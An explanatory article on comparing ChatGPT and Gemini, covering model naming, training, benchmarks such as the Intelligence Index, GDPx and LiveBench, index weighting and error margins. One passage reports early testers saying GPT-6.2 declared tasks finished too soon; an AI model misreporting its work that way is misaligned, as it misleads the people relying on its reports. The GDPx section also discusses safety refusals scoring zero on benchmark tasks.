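# Comparing ChatGPT and Gemini: what comparisons of capability, architecture and deployment can and cannot establish

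## What is being compared when ChatGPT is compared with Gemini?

ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Gemini, made by Google, are AI assistants. A person types a request, speaks it or uploads a file, and the assistant returns text, images, speech or finished work such as a slide deck. Both rely mainly on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. The two services offer mostly the same things, so journalists, testing firms, academics and the companies themselves keep comparing them, and the results often conflict.

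Some of the disagreement comes from the names. ChatGPT is a product, with accounts, subscription plans, menus and usage limits, and the models inside it have their own names, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Google uses the name Gemini for both an app and the family of models behind it. Google Cloud's *Google models*, the company's list for developers, has more than thirty entries under the Gemini name, including models that generate video, read text aloud or help robots plan their movements. The claim that Gemini beats ChatGPT therefore means little unless the reader knows which Gemini model was compared with which model in ChatGPT.

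Even someone using ChatGPT can easily mistake which model they are testing. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and soon offered it to subscribers on Plus, a paid ChatGPT plan, but only in Work, which takes on whole projects, and Codex, which writes software. In the ordinary chat window, the best model a Plus subscriber could pick was still GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT got GPT-6, but you can't use it in Chat* described the same split on 23 September. A Plus subscriber who compared ChatGPT with Gemini that month by typing into the chat window was therefore testing the older generation. OpenAI moved the chat window to GPT-6 on 7 October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

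Google has also changed which model a menu label in the Gemini app selects. According to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), users could choose "Thinking" to get Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. A month later, "Thinking" gave them Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model, and Gemini 3 Pro had moved to a new menu item called "Pro". Two reviewers who both wrote that they had used Gemini "on Thinking" could therefore have tested different models.

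### How a chat model is made and used

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short units of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. In its announcement of CellGemma, a model for cell biology, Google DeepMind says that a standard language model splits an unfamiliar gene name into several tokens, so it added nearly 20,000 new tokens to represent each human gene as one (reprinted in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI and Google each divide text into tokens by their own rules, so a million tokens does not hold exactly the same amount of text at both companies, and comparisons of price or capacity per token are slightly inexact.

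Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model is usually a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer has many layers, and each layer calculates how much every earlier token matters to the current one and combines their information accordingly. "Architecture" means the network's design: the number and kind of layers, how they connect, and variants such as the mixture of experts, which uses only some of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token.

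In pre-training, the first of two main stages of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and scores its prediction of each token. The penalty for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the average penalty. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

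After pre-training alone, a network continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers improve this through post-training, or tuning, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's choices between rival answers, and by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success, such as writing code that passes its tests. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*, reported that Astra drew on advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. So when one model outperforms another, the cause may be the design, the data or the tuning, and a score alone does not separate their effects.

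Several settings affect a finished model's output. One is the context window, the number of tokens the model can use at once, including the conversation so far and any files. Gemini 4 Neon has a window of one million tokens, very roughly 750,000 English words, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, a software vendor's post, puts Astra's at about 1,050,000. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini models*, gives nearly the same limit, 1,048,576 tokens, for Gemini 3 Pro, which is a year older than Neon, so a larger window cannot explain any improvement since then.

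Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works on a problem before it replies. More effort usually makes answers slower, more expensive and, on hard problems, better. Neon has four levels. In the ChatGPT chat window, the scale runs from Instant to Extra High, and a separate Pro option switches to a different model, GPT-6 Astra. The two companies' scales have no common unit, so "high" at Google need not involve the same amount of work as "high" at OpenAI.

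A model on its own produces only tokens. To use a tool, such as web search or code execution, it writes a request in an agreed format. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as more tokens. A harness can also give a model memory, let it retry after a failure, or run several copies of it. In Antigravity, Google's programming environment, one command starts a team of agents that divide a task and test their work as they go. OpenAI brought parallel agents to GPT-6 Pro in the chat window on 16 October.

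People use a model through either an app or an application programming interface (API). In an app, the company adds its own instructions, filters, tools and limits. Through an API, a developer's program sends text straight to a named model, and the developer pays by the token. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the API price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, four times the price of GPT-6.2 Sol. The app and the API also offer different models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October but kept it in the API, and it never offered GPT-6.1 Terra, released later that month, in ChatGPT. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints both notices.

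### The line-up in early December 2026

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Google followed in 2023 with an assistant called Bard and introduced a family of models called Gemini that December. In February 2024 it renamed Bard after the models, so "Gemini" came to mean both the assistant and the models. Google also used the name Gemini Advanced for a paid version but later dropped it, leaving only "Gemini" above the menu of models, as 9to5Google's *What are the Gemini app's free, AI Pro, and AI Ultra limits* noted. Both companies have replaced their models many times since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* run from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4, and 9to5Mac followed ChatGPT from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, including GPT-5.2, which OpenAI rushed out in December 2025 in response to Gemini.

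These are the main general-purpose models now on offer:

| Company | Model | Release (2026) | Intended use, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | The hardest projects |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Everyday work at lower cost |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Fast, affordable everyday work; serves free ChatGPT users |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Coding, office work, cyber defence |
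| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | General access 10 November | Advanced reasoning and long tasks |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Strong performance at higher speed and lower cost than Carbon |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | Quick tasks and everyday coding |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July | Light work at minimal cost |

The OpenAI descriptions come from two of the company's own announcements, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new generation, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) gave the later dates. *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026) places Hydrogen in the same month. *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (Constantin, 2026) covered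 the July launch of Flash-Lite.

The newest release from either company is Gemini 4 Live, a voice model that Google announced on 2 December. OpenAI's most recent model notice, from 24 November, covers healthcare versions of Astra and Sol. Older models stay in service alongside the new ones. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in Work, Codex and the API in November, while the chat window for paying customers had been running on GPT-6 Sol since October.

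Neither company's names make clear what they refer to. Google Cloud describes Argon and Carbon with identical sentences. "Pro" is a subscription plan at both companies, a reasoning option in ChatGPT and a line of older Gemini models. The line-up also changes quickly. By OpenAI's own dates, the company released seven general-purpose GPT-6 models in the eleven weeks from 3 September to 17 November. A comparison without a date and a full model name is hard to use even a month later.

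Even a full model name sometimes doesn't identify exactly what was tested. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If so, those reviewers and the public used different versions under the same name.

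### Four comparisons under one headline

A headline such as "Gemini overtakes ChatGPT" could refer to a test of two models, a review of two apps, a report on two businesses or a claim about two network designs. Evidence from one of these comparisons does not by itself support a conclusion about the others.

Launch tables and most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, compare one model with another. When Google launched Neon, it compared the model with GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026) reported that Neon came out ahead on most of the listed tests. Such a finding requires identical tasks and scoring, exact model versions, a stated effort level for each model, and the same harness on both sides. If a tester runs Neon in Antigravity and Sol in Codex, the result compares two combinations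 of model and software, which may be just what a programmer wants to know but does not isolate the models. The result also covers only the models tested. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper model, so a win over Sol does not establish how Neon would do against Astra.

Someone choosing a subscription needs to compare the two products. The relevant evidence comes from testing ordinary accounts with default settings and realistic tasks, with the plan, country and date recorded. Model benchmarks omit much of what matters in this comparison. The Gemini app can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and YouTube, and ChatGPT can connect to iCloud mail and calendars. For a person who wants help with a crowded inbox, the connection to that inbox may matter more than several points on a reasoning test. A strong model in the API also doesn't help a customer whose plan leaves it out.

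Investors and regulators more often compare the companies, by users, revenue, computing power or pace of release. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), an account of its September developer conference. Comparing that figure with Google's requires deciding who counts as a Gemini user, because Google also builds the models into Search, Chrome and Google Meet. A person who reads a Gemini-written summary in Search may never have opened the Gemini app. A fair comparison needs usage counts that cover the same period and use the same definition, and audited accounts where money is at issue. Even a sound count measures reach, which depends on price, habit and what comes installed on a phone as well as on quality.

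Comparing architectures requires a description of how each network is built and an experiment that changes the design while holding the data and tuning fixed. Scores from finished commercial models cannot replace that experiment, because those models differ in design, data and tuning at once. CellGemma shows how much a model's abilities can change while its design stays nearly constant. Google DeepMind built it on the architecture of a small version of Gemma 4, an open model for writing, coding and reasoning, added gene tokens, and trained it on more than 564 million cell states. The new data and vocabulary gave this general-purpose design the ability to predict how human cells respond to drugs.

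## On which dimensions are they compared, and do the rankings agree?

Tests of OpenAI's and Google's models cover at least nine dimensions: expert knowledge, mathematics, coding, professional work, long documents, images and video, invented answers, price and speed. A model can lead on some of these and trail on others, so an overall ranking depends on which ones the tester includes. Many current results come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own and other people's benchmarks and combines nine of them into one number, the Intelligence Index.

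### How testers measure each dimension

A common test of expert knowledge and reasoning is HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI compiled from very hard academic questions. It has 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning, which the model answers without web search or other tools. Another language model compares each answer with the official one, and the score is the share that match. Exams of this kind quickly become too easy. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, an older set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had nearly solved it. The abstract-reasoning tests in the ARC-AGI series have the same problem. On the third edition, ARC Prize's *Results* list 100% for GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, scores so close to the maximum that the test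 can show almost no difference between the models.

The Intelligence Index has no separate mathematics test. It covers mathematics through HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, 17 of them mathematical, that Stanford researchers built with working scientists. The model works at a command line for up to 1,000 steps and passes a task only if its result passes every check in a prepared suite. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and averages the results. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the index, so its mathematical tasks make up about 3.6%, and a high index score is weak evidence that a model is good at mathematics.

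Coding tests now mostly have a model do a programmer's job from start to finish. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 tasks, each a change to a real open-source project, and is meant to measure whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. Automatic tests check the code, and a language model checks it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the rest can earn partial credit. Google also runs a coding test for Android apps. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28.0%, ahead of Google's own, newer Gemini 4 Carbon at 23.3%, but their ranges of uncertainty, 13.3 to 42.0 and 11.3 to 36.7, overlap almost completely.

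Professional work is harder to grade, because a good report or slide deck has no single correct form. AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built for this purpose, has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, with thousands of emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts as source material. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check each submission against fixed criteria, and also compare pairs of submissions and pick the one with the better analysis or the better presentation. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side beats the other. On the tax tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, by contrast, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the rubric. GPT-6 Astra passed in 4.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 3.2%, both behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 10.8%.

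Surge AI, a data company, also made GDP.pdf, which tests work on long documents with 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional PDFs. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 33.4% at high reasoning effort but 28.0% at the higher xhigh setting, so more reasoning effort does not always improve the score. The score also depends on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis gives the models extracted text and page images and uses an OpenAI model as judge, while Surge AI sends the raw PDF to each provider and uses a Google model as judge. Artificial Analysis therefore warns against comparing its figures with Surge AI's.

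For images, a long-standing test is MMMU Pro, which has 1,730 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. A program counts the correct answers. Video is harder to compare fairly because Neon accepts video and speech as input, whereas Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile of OpenAI's model, lists only text and images. To test both models on the same film, a tester would have to cut it into still frames for Astra, and its score would then depend on the frames as well as the model.

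AA-Omniscience measures how often models invent answers, which researchers call hallucination. It has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a judge marks each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all questions. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. When Sol failed to answer correctly, it almost always gave a false answer instead of a partial one or none, and Astra did so about half the time.

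Cost per task differs from the price per token that companies advertise. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks in it. GPT-6 Astra's list price is more than three times Neon's, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens against $3 and $15. Yet the two cost nearly the same per task at their top settings, $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra and $6.44 for Neon, so Astra must have used far fewer tokens. Astra's cost also depends heavily on effort, falling to $1.42 per task at the low setting.

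Speed shows the same pattern. Neon produces about 110 tokens a second and GPT-6 Astra 37, but Neon took about 21 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra 23.3. At low effort, Astra needed 3.9 minutes. It began to reply after about three seconds at low effort and almost four minutes at maximum effort. That delay matters much more to someone chatting than to someone who has left the model to write a report.

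### Building one number from many

A composite index is a weighted average. The tester gives each benchmark a weight, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

Index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index gives a quarter of the total to each of four categories:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
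|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AutomationBench-AA has 657 office workflows across simulated apps such as Gmail and Slack, and a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any of its rules. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks, and CritPt has research-level physics problems. The AA-Omniscience share is 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding invented answers.

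Percentages go straight into the formula, but an Elo rating has no fixed maximum, so it has to be converted first. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Neon's rating of 1,700 becomes 0.6, which at a weight of 15% gives 9 of its 61 points. The firm fixes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, but the published rating can change later. A reader who recalculates a total may therefore not get the official figure, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out.

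The index treats each effort setting as a separate entry. Neon has 61 points at xhigh and about 60 at high, and its headline rank is based on the xhigh score. A person who uses Neon at a lower setting will not get the performance that rank is based on.

The choice of judges could also affect the result, because a judge might favour answers written in the style of its own model family. OpenAI models do the language-model grading for four tests (FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond) that together make up 45% of the index. The risk is smaller than it would be if the judge were picking the answer it preferred, because it mostly checks an answer against a reference or a single criterion, and on GDP.pdf it isn't told which model wrote the answer.

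Weights can decide a ranking by themselves. Take two invented models, P and Q, and two tests:

| | Coding score | Document score | Total if coding counts 50% | Total if coding counts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70 | 50 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Model Q | 60 | 62 | 61.0 | 60.8 |

Q wins with equal weights, but P wins when coding counts for 60%, and the order flips at about 54.5%. Changing the weights can reverse the order whenever each model leads on at least one test, but not when one model leads on every test.

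Something similar happened to GPT-6 Astra in September. On the 3rd, the day OpenAI announced it, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed GPQA Diamond, repaired some of the grading and gave more weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. Astra was now four points above Sol, ahead of Muse Spark and second overall. OpenAI had not changed the model, but it did well on the new tests. On GDP.pdf, for example, Astra scored 33.2% and Sol 28.2%. Another version later that month, with two more new tests, put Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points.

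The firm said it made these changes because models had outgrown the old tests and because private questions make it harder for companies to game the results. Both are good reasons, but the changes mean that a score is comparable only with other scores from the same version. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 61 from September matches Neon's 61 from November, but Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 on the current version.

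No set of weights suits everyone, and Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for particular professions. Its Finance & Accounting Index gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 30%, twice its weight in the general index.

### Three rankings in November 2026

Between 18 and 26 November, three reports ranked the newest models from both companies and reached different results:

| Ranking | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
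|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 2nd | 61 points (3rd) | 60 points |
| GDPx | 19.3% (1st) | 10.1% (6th) | 10.9% (5th) |
| LiveBench 2.0 | 84.9% (tied 2nd) | 87.4% (1st) | 83.3% (7th) |

Even the ranking of Google's two models depends on the benchmark. Neon is four points ahead of Carbon on LiveBench and one point ahead on the Intelligence Index, but slightly behind on GDPx.

GDPx comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, described 206 tasks in eleven fields, which they prepared with 14 specialist data suppliers. LiveBench 2.0 comes from the AI company Abacus AI and has seven groups of tasks. Its figures here are secondhand and deserve less weight than those that the testers published themselves. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI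 and Anthropic*, took them from BenchLeader, a site that tracks leaderboards, which had read them on 20 November from LiveBench data dated 6 November. Neither Astra nor Neon was publicly available until more than a week after 6 November. The likeliest explanation, though it is a guess, is that the date belongs to the question set, which LiveBench renews with every edition, and that LiveBench added the scores later.

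Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of fields. LiveBench covers long tasks, coding, browser use, research and design, with shorter sets on reasoning and data analysis. Neon did especially well at browser use, scoring 95.6%. GDPx has no browser category and instead covers chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, finance, law, quantitative trading, software engineering, AI alignment and the use of AI to improve AI. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out areas such as government and real estate, arguing that anyone tracking the strongest models should test them where extra ability is worth paying for. That makes sense for an investor or a chip designer, but it gives someone with ordinary office work little reason to prefer the GDPx order. The overall GDPx ranking also obscures differences between fields, since the benchmark's makers rank Astra first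 but call it bad at software engineering.

Task difficulty also matters. Astra failed about 15% of LiveBench and Neon about 13%, so their ranking there depended on a small share of the tasks. On GDPx both models failed most of the time. If every task counts equally, the scores of 19.3% and 10.1% correspond to about 40 and 21 of the 206 tasks. One model could be more dependable on routine work while the other solves more of the hardest problems, and both rankings would then be right about the tasks they include. Kan and colleagues go further, claiming that GDPx captures the true order of the models in frontier fields. They attribute Neon's popularity on social media to users who rarely give a model problems hard enough to show the difference. Their results support the GDPx order for the eleven fields they chose, but cannot show that those were the right fields to choose.

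A score of 19.3% against 10.1% does not make Astra twice as capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* illustrates the point with a school test, where scoring six out of ten against another pupil's four does not mean being 50% better at mathematics. The ratio depends on how many easy and hard questions the examiner set.

Strict grading can widen a gap further. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, and an answer must meet all of them. If a model meets each criterion 92% of the time, and success on one criterion doesn't affect the others, it will pass about 34% of its tasks (0.92¹³). A model that meets each criterion 90% of the time will pass about 25%. A two-point difference on each criterion therefore becomes a difference of more than eight points in the score. In GDPx, the law and finance tasks normally use all-or-nothing grading too.

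Refusals also complicate the GDPx result. OpenAI and Anthropic run safety classifiers that block requests on dangerous subjects. These sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task scores zero, like a wrong answer. Neon had the best biology score, and Kan and colleagues think the likely reason is that its rivals refused more often. They also found that GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers were weaker than its predecessor's, but that the model itself now refused tasks the older classifiers would have blocked.

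For this reason SemiAnalysis publishes a second GDPx ranking, which leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI comes first in both. The firm says a reader could defend either ranking as correct, and the choice depends on the question. A refusal is useless to a biologist who needs an answer, so a zero is fair in that case. To measure what the network can do, it makes more sense to leave out the refused tasks. Because the second ranking changes both the fields and the grading, a model's rise or fall between the two does not measure the effect of refusals alone. Refusals cannot explain Astra's lead over Neon on GDPx, because they lower Astra's score.

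The tests agree more closely on cost. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI's models gave the best performance for the money at nearly every price level on GDPx. On LiveBench, Faisal reported a cost per successful task of $1.94 for Astra and $2.65 for Neon, even though Astra's tokens cost well over twice as much.

### One ability or many?

Across a wider range of models, however, the tests mostly agree. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a reasoning test almost as well as the ranking on another coding test.

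Benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 can still rank models differently. If the scores follow a bell curve, two such benchmarks will put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. Agreement is probably lower for models released close together, such as Astra and Neon, which came out one day apart. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlation, and that benchmarks covering only a short period may disagree. The best models also tend to have similar scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models on individual tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning.

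Epoch AI uses this agreement to build a composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at each level of general capability. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models that have taken several benchmarks, and results on harder benchmarks carry more information. To fix the scale, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because no one sets the weights by hand, the method avoids arguments about them, but a model that excels in one specialty can get a low score.

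In late 2025, after Google launched Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks, Epoch AI asked how much of the variation in models' benchmark scores a single factor could explain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, then the next such sum that is independent of the first. Epoch AI used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, kept each model's best result and estimated missing scores from similar models.

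The largest component explained about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model that scored high on this component tended to do well across the benchmarks. Filling in missing scores from similar models may have made the scores look somewhat more uniform than they were.

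Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and only barely. It had positive weights on tests where a model operates a computer or completes office tasks, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so no Gemini model appeared at either end. All these models are at least a year old, and Astra and Neon may differ in other ways.

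Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In its "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In its "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and companies pay to train for each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude-like component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and office agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, a lead for Astra in chip design is a poor guide to how well it will browse the web, and a buyer needs a test close to the intended work.

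Epoch AI suggests distinguishing the two possibilities by testing an unusual skill that no company has trained for and checking whether scores on it still follow the general component. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish what they train their models on, so nobody outside the companies can be certain which skills qualify.

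## How large must a gap be before it means anything?

Even on a well-chosen test, one model can score higher than another by luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. A buyer wants to know how the model would do on the whole set. The benchmark score only estimates that, and another draw would have given a somewhat different score.

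### From a score to a margin of error

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of the larger set correctly. On any one question it scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result (its average squared distance from the mean) is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is the square root of the result:

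SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In practice the tester uses the observed score for *p*. The score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, and testers usually report that range as the margin of error. Because *n* is under the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

A comparison involves two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the variances add:

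SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

When both scores are about equally uncertain, the gap between them is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either one.

### One question on GPQA Diamond

SlashGear's *3 Things ChatGPT Does Better Than Gemini* puts ChatGPT ahead on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, because GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%. The companies reported these scores themselves, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The test has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so the scores correspond to 183 and 182 correct answers, a difference of one question.

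Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gap has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% margin of error of 5.3. The results are compatible with anything from a Gemini lead of nearly five points to a ChatGPT lead of nearly six. If the two models were equally able and made their mistakes independently, one would still finish at least one question ahead more than 90% of the time.

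The companies may have averaged several runs. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Pro 93.2%, or 184.5 correct answers out of 198, which no single run could produce. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on a later Gemini model, describes averaging over several trials on smaller benchmarks. Averaging removes some of the luck within a run, but every run uses the same 198 questions. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test and still measured standard errors of 2.2 points for GPT-5 and 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it tried different prompts and settings on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that spread was not statistically significant.

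Later results have been just as close. On 1 September 2026, the testing company Vals AI listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on *GPQA Diamond* with 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20%. This time Google led, by half a question. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

### Two gaps on GDPx

On GDPx, the SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 specialist tasks, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is much larger. The table treats every task as simply right or wrong. Its last column accounts for both models taking the same test, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their results.

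| Comparison | Gap in points | 95% margin, separate samples | 95% margin, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 over Gemini 3 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 0.5 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra over Gemini 4 Neon, GDPx | 9.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemini 4 Neon, GDPx | 0.8 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Astra's lead over Neon is larger than the margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Carbon's lead over Neon is less than two tasks and means nothing by itself. Astra's first place is less secure than its lead over Google, because Kan and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%, 2.9 points behind, and the margin on that gap is about 7 points.

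Some GDPx fields allow partial credit, so the margins in the table are, if anything, slightly too wide. A score that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 never varies more than a right-or-wrong score with the same average.

### Why the same questions help

When two models answer the same questions, the gap between their scores comes only from questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally able, each of these questions is like a coin toss. GPT-5.2's one-question lead on GPQA Diamond means that it got one more of them right than the other model did. The split could be 1 to 0, 5 to 4 or 8 to 7, and it is always as even as an odd number allows. Eight heads and seven tails would not suggest that a coin is biased, so this lead is no evidence that GPT-5.2 is more able, however similar the two models' answers were.

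Miller calculates the paired standard error from the two separate ones and *r*, the correlation between the models' scores question by question:

SE of the paired gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation is usually positive because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing narrows the margin of error without further testing. Miller illustrates this with two invented models on real tests. One leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, and the paired interval runs from 1.2 to 3.8, so the lead is significant. The same model trails by 3.1 points on a coding test with 164 questions, but the interval runs from −7.2 to +1.0, so this larger gap could be due to chance.

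The calculation needs each model's result on each question. A launch table of percentages doesn't include these results. Google DeepMind also takes most of its rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports, so readers usually have to use the wider margin.

### Questions that come in groups

The standard formula assumes that each question is drawn independently. Many tests break this assumption, for instance by asking several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for the correlation between results within a group.

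Allowing for related questions can make the standard error much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage, instead of treating them as independent, roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but grew by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

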